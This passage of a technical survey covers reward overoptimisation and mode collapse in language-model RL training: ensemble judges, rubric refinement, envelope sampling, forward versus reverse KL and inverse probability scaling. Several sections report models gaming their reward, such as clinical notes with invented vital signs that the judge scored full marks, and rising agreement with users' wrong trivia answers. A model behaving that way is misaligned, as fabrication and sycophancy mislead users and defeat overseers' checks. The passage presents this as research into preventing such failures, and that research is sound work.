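Using several language models as judges has the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems, using the combined reward from a group of evaluators. The model's accuracy rose at first, then fell while the combined reward kept rising. Much the same had happened with a single evaluator.

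The uncertainty estimates look better when measured on ordinary answers. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. None was best in every setting, but all predicted preferences with an average calibration error below 0.1. However, these tests used a fixed set of answers, so no policy was exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tests its uncertainty estimates during training. It uses conformal prediction, which sets error ranges from a model's past mistakes, to adjust how much each reward influences GRPO's updates. On three preference datasets, this reduced reward hacking compared with standard GRPO. Imperfect uncertainty estimates can therefore still help, but they offer little protection against the errors they miss.

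### Making the highest scores more accurate

More accurate rewards would reduce the need to estimate their uncertainty. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy matters most among the best answers. In their analysis, the true rewards of the original model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy rewards have the same spread but may put the answers in the wrong order. Training with a KL penalty weights each answer by exp(R/β). At β = 0.1, the top tenth of answers by proxy reward receives 63% of the probability, and the bottom half less than 1%. Mixing up bad and mediocre answers therefore does little harm, provided the proxy ranks the best answers correctly.

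The method scores answers with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. Another model, GPT-4.1, compares the two highest-scoring answers to a prompt and adds criteria that separate them. On a medical question, for example, it added a requirement to mention urgent imaging, which only one of two previously tied answers met. The process then repeats with the new rubric.

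The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. They also measured how often the rubrics picked the better of two strong answers.

| Rubric | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Accuracy on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Refined on four varied pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

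GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so these gains partly measure agreement with GPT-4.1. But the score on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by experts, also rose from 0.300 to 0.351. The refined rubrics delayed overoptimisation but did not prevent it. They gave the better of two strong answers a higher score less than half of the time, with ties counted as errors.

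### The comparison on moral reasoning

If the reward is good enough, maximising it may work well even on questions with several defensible answers. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) expected moral questions to favour methods that preserve variety instead. They tested this in March 2026 on MoReBench, a set of moral problems with human-written criteria. Its Public part contains real-world dilemmas, and its Theory part requires reasoning within a given philosophy, such as utilitarianism.

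An answer's reward was the weighted share of good criteria it met minus the weighted share of bad ones. GPT-5 normally judges answers on the benchmark but was too expensive to use in training, so the researchers trained a small model, based on Qwen3-1.7B, to imitate its judgments. This model agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of judgments for Public and 69% for Theory.

One study compared FlowRL, which trains a language model to match a distribution defined by the rewards, with four reward-maximising methods: PPO, GRPO, REINFORCE++ and DAPO. The last two are related policy gradient methods with changes meant to make training more stable or efficient. The table gives the average score of a single answer.

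| Method | Public, Qwen2.5-7B | Public, Llama3.1-8B | Theory, Qwen2.5-7B | Theory, Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

DAPO scored highest in all four columns, so variety was not necessary for a high score. FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO in every column, so DAPO's lead over GRPO, which also maximises reward, was always larger than its lead over FlowRL. The details of the algorithm therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between maximising and matching.

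Zhang, Liu and colleagues explain the result by how high-scoring answers are distributed. They collected 500 such answers to each question, converted them into numerical representations of their meaning, and plotted these in two dimensions. In the six cases they show, the mathematics answers formed several clusters, while the moral answers formed one. If nearly all good answers are alike, a maximising method loses little by concentrating on them, while FlowRL gives some probability to lower-scoring answers.

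In one dilemma, a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities in return for a positive review of a poor dress. The researchers print two answers from each of DAPO, REINFORCE++ and FlowRL. All six recommend writing an honest but constructive review and speaking privately with the brand.

The clusters may reflect the rubric as much as they reflect morality. An answer scores highly only if it meets the listed criteria, and answers that meet the same criteria tend to look alike. Zhang, Liu and colleagues limit their conclusion to the current way of building rewards and say more benchmarks are needed.

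The study also does not show whether variety protects against a flawed judge. One learned judge supplied the training rewards, and the results are average scores. A policy that exploited the judge's errors could score well, just as always choosing A scores well on the proxy when A is worthless. The paper does not state whether the small judge or GPT-5 gave the final scores. Scoring with GPT-5 would reveal some of the small judge's mistakes, but not those the small judge had learned from GPT-5.

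### Forward KL and entropy in mathematics

Mathematics is the harder case for this argument because its good answers appeared more varied, but extra randomness can be a disadvantage there too. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems with either a forward or a reverse KL penalty. Reverse KL worked better, and they suggest that forward KL kept the policy's entropy too high for mathematics.

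They measured pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts is correct. With one common way of estimating the penalty, reverse KL scored higher than forward KL on five of six tests, even though varied attempts should help on this measure. On MATH500, for example, reverse KL scored 84.8% and forward KL 75.6%. The exception was AIME25, a set of competition problems, where forward KL scored 18.9% and reverse KL 11.8%.

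The result depends on how the penalty is implemented. When the researchers subtracted a baseline from the estimated penalty, forward KL scored higher on MATH500, 75.2% to 68.3%. The experiment also used only one small model and did not separately test the explanation about entropy. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the researchers' own version of the reverse KL penalty kept entropy higher than the usual version did. The model also solved more problems with it, so high entropy is not always harmful in mathematics.

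### Choosing which outputs to label

The most direct way to improve a proxy is to correct it with true labels, but experts can label only a few outputs, so it matters which ones they label. A random sample from the original model would contain few of the outputs that training later makes common, as with the earlier judge that overrated 1% of outputs. In October 2026, Dandapanthula and colleagues proposed envelope sampling, which chooses the outputs to label so that the corrected judge is safer to optimise.

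Their analysis compares a model trained on the corrected judge with one trained on the true value. The first model's shortfall on the KL-regularised objective is at most

(1/2β) × coverage × remaining error,

where the remaining error is the variance of the corrected judge's mistakes over the outputs that might be labelled. Coverage is the largest factor by which training could make any output more probable than it is in the labelling sample. It is large when training could make an output common but the labels rarely include it.

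Envelope sampling minimises the worst-case coverage. It considers every reward function within a set distance of the judge and asks how probable each output could become after training on one of them. The highest such probabilities, rescaled to add up to one, form the envelope. If the judge is wrong by at most M on any output, an output's probability before rescaling is

s / (s + (1 − s) exp(−2M/β)),

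where s is its probability after training on the uncorrected judge.

With the four candidates, β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, training on the proxy gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 and 0.0002. For M = 0.2, the envelope assigns 34% of the labels to A, 33% each to B and C, and 0.4% to D. D gets few labels because no error of that size could make it competitive. If A were worthless, its error of 1.0 would exceed the assumed limit, but A would still get a third of the labels. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption about distance "typically cannot be verified".

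In practice, the method first trains a model on the uncorrected judge and draws samples from it. It then keeps all or most of the outputs to which this model assigns low probability and discards more of the likely ones.

In a test of the method, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical visits. The judge rewarded notes for being complete, which included reporting vital signs such as blood pressure. In one visit, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The note gave invented figures, including a blood pressure of 120/80, and the judge gave it full marks.

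GPT-5.6 stood in for expert reviewers. It labelled eight notes, and another version of the model used the labels to rewrite the judge's rubric. These are the results after 128 training updates, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Quality according to GPT-5.6 | Notes with at least three invented vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.651 | 1.6% |
| Trained after labelling the original model's notes | 0.563 | 19.8% |
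| Trained after labelling envelope samples | 0.658 | 1.0% |

Eight well-chosen labels prevented most of the harm. But the gain over the untrained model was only 0.007, far smaller than the margin of error, so the experiment shows that the method made training safer but doesn't show that it improved the notes.

The second test used trivia questions for which the user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Before training, Qwen3.8-27B chose the user's answer over the correct one 3.1% of the time. The researchers calculated the effect of training exactly. Optimising for the uncorrected judge's reward raised the error rate to 37.7%. When they corrected the judge with 256 labels on the original model's answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those labels went to correct answers. With 256 envelope labels, the error rate fell to 2.1%.

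The researchers also tried a simpler method, which did nearly as well in some cases. They labelled samples taken directly from the model trained on the uncorrected judge, without the envelope's reweighting. With this method, 1 of 192 clinical notes contained severe fabrication after 64 updates, compared with 4 with the envelope and 29 when they labelled the original model's notes. On the trivia questions, the same method gave an error rate of 4.8% after 256 labels.

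The reweighting made more difference in a simulation where the judge overrated four bad outputs by different amounts, giving them scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. A model trained on this judge mostly produces the output that scores 8, so labelling its samples corrected that score but not the other three. With the envelope, the labels were spread over all four outputs. After 64 labels, the result fell short of training on the true value by less than 0.2 with the envelope and by more than 3.4 with the simpler method.

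## What causes the collapse: the objective, the direction of the divergence, or sampling noise

Trained language models often produce less varied outputs than their target distributions allow. Researchers have offered three explanations. The first is that maximising expected reward favours whichever solution is already common. The second is that minimising reverse KL makes the model settle on a single mode. The third is that random errors build up because each training step learns from a limited number of samples.

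### How much variety language models lose

In *MaD-RL*, a study from Meta, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct to use five languages about equally often for mathematics (English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi and French) and five for code (Python, C++, Java, Go and JavaScript). They then trained the model with GRPO and rewarded only correct answers. The prompts never asked for a particular language. The model came to favour Chinese on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and Spanish on the harder MATH problems. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, it mostly went back to Python.

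The target distribution alone is unlikely to explain this. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.04, and with right-or-wrong rewards, a weight this small makes the target almost the same as the starting model with its wrong answers removed. The starting model got 60.5% of its Hindi answers on GSM8K right. If that model used the five languages equally often, Hindi would make up at least 12% of the target.

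Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, looked for the training stage at which variety disappears. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks from versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter language model, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version reasons at length before answering, and the Instruct version answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then DPO (direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers), then reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero versions skipped the first two stages. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

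| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of Think's loss of variety came before any reward training. Its fine-tuning data, about 2.3 million worked answers, came from only two other models. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL from its training data, which is a "mass-covering" objective, but it still produces a narrow model if the data are narrow. Reinforcement learning changed average variety much less, although on GSM8K it reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. RL-Zero kept far more variety but learned less. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

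Some loss of variety is welcome, because a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer different mistakes to offer. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, separate this effect from real narrowing. If ρ is the share of answers that are correct, the entropy of the policy is

H(π) = h(ρ) + ρ H(correct answers) + (1 − ρ) H(wrong answers),

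where h(ρ) is the entropy of the right-or-wrong split and never exceeds log 2. In their experiments the wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of the correct ones. Suppose the two entropies are 60 and 20 nats. Raising accuracy from 30% to 80% then lowers the total from 48.6 to 28.5, although neither group of answers has become less varied.

Karouzos and colleagues made a similar separation by comparing only the correct answers. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83% of the loss in variety remained, and in mathematics 57% to 64% remained. On two coding tests, 38% and less than 10% remained, so most of the variety lost there was among wrong answers.

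Training can also make the lost alternatives harder to recover through prompting. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of a disagreement about values, such as individualism over collectivism. The favoured side came to dominate answers to neutral prompts, as intended, but the models also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to. Fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning all had this effect, and with DPO and reinforcement learning it was stronger when regularisation was weaker. Usually the models could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view. Further training on that recognition task alone restored much of the lost ability.

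### Expected reward and the rich-get-richer effect

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, by Sinha, Elango and Liu, traces the collapse to a feedback loop. A policy gradient method updates a solution's probability each time the policy samples that solution, so common solutions receive more updates than rare ones. If the updates are positive, the common solutions become even more common.

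To derive the size of the effect, give each solution an adjustable number z, called a logit, and let the policy be

π_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_k).

Raising z_i by a small amount changes log π_k by −π_i times that amount for every other solution k, and changes log π_i by (1 − π_i) times that amount. The slope of the expected reward J with respect to z_i is therefore

Σ π_k R_k × (change in log π_k) = π_i R_i − π_i Σ π_k R_k = π_i (R_i − J).

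The factor R_i − J is the solution's advantage, the amount by which it beats the average. If training follows this slope continuously, the logarithm of the ratio between two solutions changes at the rate

d/dt log(π_i/π_j) = π_i (R_i − J) − π_j (R_j − J).

Suppose three answers have rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so the first two answers each have an advantage of 0.2. The log-ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04, even though both answers have the same reward.

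Sinha and colleagues conclude that the ratio grows exponentially and that collapse is inevitable. Their equation is right, but the rate does not stay at 0.04. The advantage of a good answer equals the probability of failure, so the push fades as failures disappear. If there had been no bad answer to begin with, the good answers would have had no advantage and the ratio would never have moved. Solving the equation for the example gives these times:

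| Split between the good answers | Failures remaining | Time if the rate stayed at 0.04 | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% to 37.5% (start) | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% to 25% | 2% | 15 | 32 |
| 90% to 10% | 0.1% | 42 | 510 |
| 99% to 1% | 0.0007% | 102 | 69,000 |

The split keeps widening, so the policy collapses with endless training. But the split takes almost 700 times as long to reach 99% to 1% as it would under steady exponential growth. GRPO usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, so the advantage of a good answer fades more slowly as failures become rare. With 1% failures, it is about 0.1 instead of 0.01.

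The drift also depends on how training measures the size of a step. An ordinary gradient measures it in the logits. A natural gradient measures it by how far the policy itself moves, in KL divergence. In this simple model, that cancels the factor π_i, and the equation becomes

d/dt log(π_i/π_j) = R_i − R_j.

Two equally good answers now keep their ratio. The example ends at 62.5% and 37.5%, which is the starting policy with its failures filtered out. Huang and colleagues prove a closely related result for an ideal update that maximises reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy. This update multiplies the probabilities of all answers with the same reward by the same factor. Actual language models may not behave this way, because their answers share parameters, so changing the probability of one answer affects the others.

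Adding an entropy bonus or a KL penalty changes the objective, so the equation no longer applies unmodified. In the example, an entropy bonus with weight β adds about −0.22β to the initial rate, so the probabilities of the two good answers start to converge if β is above 0.18. With a smaller β they first move apart, but the reward's effect shrinks as failures become rarer while the bonus's effect remains, so the two answers eventually become equally likely. With a KL penalty, they return to their ratio under the reference policy.

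Maximising expected reward forces a collapse when the rewards differ. The natural gradient then moves probability to the highest-reward answer at a constant exponential rate, and the step size does not change where training ends. When answers are equally good, expected reward is the same however probability is divided among them, so the drift towards one of them comes from how training maximises it.

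In one experiment in the paper, the policy collapsed more than the objective requires. Two outcomes on a grid had the same reward, but 35 routes led to one and 7 to the other. If an entropy bonus treats all routes alike, as in the earlier discussion of GFlowNets, the best policy reaches the second outcome in 7 of every 42 samples. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both outcomes early in training, but by the end it produced the first nearly every time.

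### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues remove the feedback by dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome. A rare outcome gets fewer updates but a larger reward each time, and the two effects cancel. Training treats the probability in the denominator as a fixed number, and the logits then change at the rate

dz_i/dt = R_i − π_i Σ R_k.

This is zero when π_i = R_i / Σ R_k, so the policy settles at reward-proportional sampling. In the example, the log-ratio of the two good answers now changes at a rate of −(0.5 − 0.3) × 2 = −0.4, so the gap closes ten times as fast as it opened before.

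Inverse probability scaling also changes the divergence. It changes the policy at the same rate as maximising Σ R_k log π_k, which is supervised learning with each outcome weighted by its reward. This is equivalent to minimising the forward KL from the reward-proportional distribution to the policy. The paper's convergence proof relies on a quantity that falls throughout training, which is the forward KL up to a constant. The method's success therefore can't show whether the original fault lay in expected reward or in reverse KL.

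Nobody knows the exact probability of an outcome, so the practical version, IPS-GRPO, estimates it by sampling a group of answers and measuring how often each outcome appears. It divides each answer's reward by the frequency of its outcome, or by a small minimum value if the frequency is lower, and then runs GRPO as usual. For example, if 3 of 16 answers reach the same outcome, it divides the reward for each of those 3 by 3/16.

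On a two-dimensional grid like those in the 2021 GFlowNet experiments, the method reduced the distance between the policy and the target distribution by 89%, from 0.028 with GRPO to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, it reduced the distance by only 29%, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. This is probably partly because a grid with more dimensions has many more cells, so fewer samples in a group land on the same cell. If all the outcomes in a group are different, they have the same frequency, and the correction has no effect on their relative rewards.

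The gains were larger on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with several valid solutions. A language model with 4 billion parameters had to find causal graphs that fit a set of observations, block structures that match a view from above, and Boolean formulas that fit partial data. It received a reward of 1 for any valid solution. The table gives the share of all valid solutions that appeared in the model's samples after training.

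| Task | IPS-GRPO | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 43.9% | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Block structures | 90.0% | 31.6% | 26.9% |
| Boolean formulas | 60.7% | 9.5% | 10.7% |

These puzzles suit the method because a program can recognise when two answers are the same and each puzzle has a limited number of solutions. The results also depend on the settings. On causal graphs, the share of solutions found ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% across the 15 combinations of group size and minimum frequency that the researchers tried, and the table shows the highest. Doubling the group size from 16 to 32 with the same minimum frequency lowered the share to 25.6%.

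In a search for molecules that bind to a coronavirus protein, IPS-GRPO found 7,371 different molecules with a reward above 0.80, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT. Above 0.85, it found 1,580, compared with 418. On a stricter task that allowed only certain reactions, it found 1,478 molecules above 0.80 and REINVENT found one. REINVENT's result on the stricter task is surprisingly weak, since it found thousands of molecules on a similar task in the MARA experiments, with a different protein and twice as many reward evaluations. IPS-GRPO's gain may also come from a weaker KL penalty. If a batch of 64 contains few repeated molecules, dividing by frequency multiplies nearly all the rewards by the same large number, which makes the penalty smaller by comparison. REINVENT might therefore have improved too with a higher reward weight.

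### Reverse KL and distribution matching

Li, Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to reverse KL in *Beyond Mode Collapse* (May 2026). Maximising reward with an entropy bonus minimises the reverse KL to a Boltzmann distribution. GRPO has no entropy bonus, so they treat it as the limit in which the bonus goes to zero. They argue that GRPO settles on the first good solution it finds because reverse KL is mode-seeking.

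However, once the bonus has gone to zero, the target Boltzmann distribution contains only the top-scoring solution, so a policy that matched it by forward KL would be just as narrow. If several solutions tie for the top score, the target contains all of them. Unlike the single bell curve in the textbook illustration, a flexible policy can match that target by minimising either divergence.

Their method, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), adds a second loss to GRPO. For each prompt it does the following:

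1. Sample a group of answers and score them.
2. Compute target shares within the group, in proportion to exp(reward/α).
3. Compute the policy's shares within the group, in proportion to the exponential of each answer's average log-probability per token.
4. Penalise the squared differences between the two sets of shares.

The best results came with α between 0.8 and 1.2. At α = 1, the target for the four earlier candidates is the Boltzmann distribution with β = 1, which assigns 14% of the probability even to the poor candidate D. This target is much flatter than the one ordinary GRPO implies, so DMPO changes the target as well as the loss.

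The squared difference DMPO uses has no direction, because swapping the two distributions leaves it unchanged. DMPO uses it instead of forward KL because the gradient of forward KL can become very large when the policy gives an answer almost no probability. DMPO compares only answers that the policy has just produced, so it cannot restore a kind of solution that has stopped appearing.

Averaging over tokens weakens the match further. Suppose two answers of 400 tokens have average probabilities per token of 0.8 and 0.7. DMPO counts the first as 8/7 times as likely as the second, but the policy produces it about 10²³ times as often. Low loss therefore doesn't mean that the policy samples answers in the target proportions, although the paper claims that it does.

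The main test was NP-Bench, a set of optimisation problems such as finding a short route through many cities. Its quality ratio compares a model's solution with a standard solver's and counts invalid solutions as zero. DMPO scored 43.9% and GRPO 40.1%. On a version with pictures, they scored 43.1% and 38.4%. Average accuracy in mathematics rose from 42.5% to 44.5%.

These are gains in quality, and the main experiments do not measure how varied the solutions were. DMPO's policy had lower entropy than GRPO's during training, which does not suggest that DMPO works by keeping the policy more random. Li and colleagues interpret the lower entropy as confident reasoning. They also tried the matching loss without GRPO's reward term and got 38.5%, close to GRPO's 38.4%. The table compares both with 43.9% for full DMPO, but that figure matches DMPO's result on the text benchmark, while GRPO's figure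 matches its result on the benchmark with pictures. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much combining the matching loss with the reward term adds.

An earlier study, *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), compared penalties in both directions by training Llama-3.1-8B to write database queries. Its forward-KL method first identifies the training problems that the original model nearly always solves. It then trains the model on the original model's correct answers to those problems and uses reinforcement learning without a penalty on the rest. The table gives accuracy on Bird, the benchmark used for training, and on Spider, which has other kinds of databases. Pass@16 again allows 16 attempts per problem.

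| Method | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one attempt | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| DAPO, no KL penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |

The runs without a penalty lost the most on Bird, so a reverse-KL penalty cannot have caused that loss. Forward and reverse KL gave nearly the same pass@16 on Bird, but forward KL kept about five points more on Spider. The difference was larger on mathematics problems, which were not part of the training. Each mathematics test allowed between 8 and 64 attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The average share solved was 61.0% with forward KL and 48.5% with reverse KL, which was below the 52.4% for GRPO without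 a penalty.

This is good evidence that rehearsing old answers prevents forgetting. It is weaker evidence about the direction of the divergence, because the forward-KL method also selects problems and uses only correct answers. When the researchers rehearsed answers to all the training problems with a Jensen–Shannon penalty, which combines both directions, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the original model, but single-attempt accuracy fell to 57.4%, below GRPO.

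MaD-RL is a cleaner test because it applies both divergences to the same explicit target. Kulkarni and colleagues chose what share of answers each language should have, then gave a bonus to answers in languages that appeared too rarely in a group. If a language should have 20% of the answers and has 10%, the bonus is 1.0 under forward KL, log 2 = 0.69 under reverse KL and 0.1 under squared error. At 1%, the bonuses are 19, 3.0 and 0.19.

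All three losses worked alongside a reward for correct answers, as did Jensen–Shannon divergence. The tests covered two targets, one even and one that excluded two languages, on three sets of problems. Reverse KL came closest to the target in five of the six cases, and squared error came last in four. When the task was only to choose among five equally correct options, with no separate reward for correctness, forward KL matched the target best. Reverse KL can therefore preserve several modes in a language model if the target contains them and training keeps sampling them.

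Sampling remained a problem with every loss. In some runs, a language in the target fell below 2% of the answers. If every answer in a group is in the same language, they all get the same bonus, and GRPO's comparison within the group cancels it. Controlling the language also lowered typical accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points compared with rewarding correctness alone.

### Noise that averages to zero

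Huang and colleagues propose that sampling noise can cause collapse even when rewards are equal and the objective doesn't favour one mode. Suppose a model samples its own answers, gives each a reward of 1 and trains on them. The answers contain no new information, and the average update is zero. But each batch contains slightly too many of some answers and too few of others, and training moves the model towards that batch. The next batch is sampled from the altered model, so nothing pulls the model back to where it started.

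In a simple example, a policy gives two answers 50% each, and one update moves it to either 60% and 40% or 40% and 60%, with equal chance. Averaged over the two outcomes, the probability of each answer is still 50%, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in both. Over many updates, such random moves can take the policy far from an even split, and different runs can end on different answers.

Entropy falls on average even when training penalises every answer. The policy samples common answers more often, so training penalises them more often, but the average update is still zero. For example, a policy might start with two answers at 60% and 40%. With probability 0.6, training penalises the common answer and the policy might move to 56% and 44%, which raises the entropy from 0.673 to 0.686. With probability 0.4, training penalises the rare answer and the policy moves to 66% and 34%, which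 lowers the entropy to 0.641. Entropy therefore rises more often than it falls, but its average after the update is 0.668, slightly below the starting value.

Huang and colleagues ran this experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with school-level mathematics problems, giving every answer a reward of −1. Most individual updates raised the entropy, but occasional large drops outweighed these increases, so entropy trended downward over the long run. Under a simple rich-get-richer account, it should have risen. However, the result comes from a single random seed.

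The theorem behind the prediction requires a condition on the curvature of the entropy. With two answers and adjustable logits, this condition holds only while the more common answer has less than about 82% of the probability. Beyond that point, a small random change in the logits raises the entropy on average. The theorem is therefore a better explanation of why an even split tends to break down than of the last stage of a collapse.

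GRPO would not change the model in this experiment, because it subtracts the group's average reward and every answer has the same reward. Its updates become noisy when rewards differ within a group. Huang and colleagues found that methods with such a baseline lost less entropy than the same methods without one, at a similar final reward. This fits their explanation, since a baseline reduces the noise without changing the average update.

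Sampling noise cannot be the whole explanation. In their reinforcement learning experiments, Dierking and colleagues calculated the average reward and the KL penalty exactly from the probabilities of the answer options, without sampling answers. The models still collapsed onto the favoured side, as we would expect when one side always has the higher reward. Noise is a better explanation when the rewards are equal. When a model had to pick 1 or 2 at random in the MARA experiments, some runs settled on 2, although 1 was more likely at the start. Rich-get-richer drift would favour 1, whereas noise could push a run towards either number.

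Huang and colleagues designed Conditional KL, a penalty that applies only to correct answers, to counter the narrowing. For each correct answer in a group, it computes the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its original probability, then subtracts the average over all the correct answers. An answer is penalised only if its probability has grown by more than this average. If every correct answer has become ten times as likely, the penalty is zero, whereas an ordinary KL penalty would penalise the improvement.

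On competition mathematics, conditional KL with a weight of 1 preserved the variety of correct answers about as well as ordinary KL with a weight of 0.3, and its accuracy was consistently higher. Training without a penalty gave higher accuracy on problems similar to the training set, but did much worse with repeated attempts on a harder set. Conditional KL is itself a reverse KL, from the policy's correct answers to the reference model's, so its success is further evidence that the direction of the divergence is not the cause of the collapse. This result does not show that sampling noise is the cause, because conditional KL would resist a rich-get-richer drift just as well.

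### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The studies so far vary several factors at once. A better test would use multiple-choice questions with two equally correct options and some wrong ones. Dierking and colleagues showed that researchers can calculate the gradient exactly from a language model's probabilities for the listed options. Researchers could start with a model that splits its correct answers 55% to 45% between the two correct options, repeat each run with many seeds, and compare four kinds of training.

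| Training | If rich-get-richer drift is the cause | If reverse KL is the cause | If noise is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, exact gradient | The more common option gains in every run | One option takes over | The split holds |
| Expected reward, exact natural gradient | The split holds | One option takes over | The split holds |
| Expected reward, natural gradient from samples | The split holds | One option takes over | Either option can win |
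| Reverse KL to an even target, exact gradient | Both options remain | One option disappears | Both options remain |

For a policy with a separate logit for each answer, the results of the three exact cases are already known mathematically. The first row follows the rich-get-richer prediction, the second row keeps its split, and the fourth keeps both options. We do not yet know how far a language model departs from these results when all its answers share the same parameters. The third row would also measure the noise directly. Doubling the number of samples per update halves the variance of each step, so if noise is responsible, the runs should spread apart about half as fast.

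## When spreading samples protects against a flawed proxy, and when it does not

A policy that keeps several kinds of solution usually gives up some proxy reward. Whether this variety protects against a flawed proxy depends on what people do with the samples. They may use a single sample as it is, test a batch and keep the best, or keep sampling until an attempt succeeds.

### One sample used without a check

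Suppose ten solutions tie for the top proxy score, but one of them is worthless and nobody knows which. A policy that always produces the same solution has a 10% chance of having settled on the worthless one, while a policy that samples all ten equally produces it 10% of the time, so the risk for a single use is the same.

Over 100 uses, both policies average 10 failures, but the concentrated policy has either 0 or 100, while the spread policy usually has between 4 and 16. Spreading leaves the expected loss unchanged but lowers the variance, which helps when losing everything at once is far worse than losing a tenth, as for a farmer who would go bankrupt if the whole harvest failed. Spreading does harm when even one failure is unacceptable, because it raises the chance of at least one failure in 100 uses from 10% to 99.997%.

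If some solutions are more likely to be good than others, spreading samples usually lowers the expected value as well. Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.9 and in the right jar with probability 0.1. Always opening the left jar finds the cookie on the first try 90% of the time. Choosing each jar with the probability that it holds the cookie succeeds only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Eysenbach and Levine note that people and many animals use this second strategy, called probability matching. In one comparison they cite, Yale students nearly always matched probabilities, while rats almost always chose the better option.

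### Batches that a test can sort

The calculation changes if a laboratory can test the candidates' true value. In the four-candidate example, if A is worthless with probability 0.5, always producing A is worth 0.5 on average and always producing B is worth 0.9, no matter how many copies the laboratory tests. The table shows the average true value of the best candidate in a batch drawn in proportion to reward, assuming the test is accurate.

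| Draws tested | If A is sound | If A is worthless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.887 | 0.553 | 0.720 |
| 2 | 0.952 | 0.766 | 0.859 |
| 3 | 0.970 | 0.848 | 0.909 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.892 | 0.939 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.900 | 0.949 |

With one or two tests, always producing B is still better. With three or more, the varied batch does better than any single candidate, because the laboratory finds out whether A is sound and usually has B or C to fall back on. Five draws include B or C with probability 1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99.

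A laboratory can reach the highest possible average, 0.95, with two tests, one of A and one of B. Random sampling is therefore a substitute for deliberately choosing a varied batch. It is useful when there are too many candidates to list, or when nobody can tell which are likely to share a flaw.

The protection also disappears if the laboratory uses the proxy again to pick from the batch, because keeping the sample with the highest proxy score is another way of maximising the proxy. A is then chosen whenever it appears. If A is worthless, the average true value falls from 0.553 for a single draw to 0.119 for the top-scoring of five and 0.016 for the top-scoring of ten.

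### Trying until something works

In 2019, Eysenbach and Levine analysed a search that continues until it succeeds. In one of their examples, a doctor does not know what illness a patient has, and the patient returns each week for another treatment until one works.

Let p_i be the probability that treatment i is the right one, and suppose that exactly one is right. A memoryless policy chooses treatment i with the same probability π_i at every visit, whatever has already failed. If treatment i is right, the policy needs 1/π_i attempts on average. Averaging over the doctor's beliefs gives

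expected attempts = Σ p_i / π_i.

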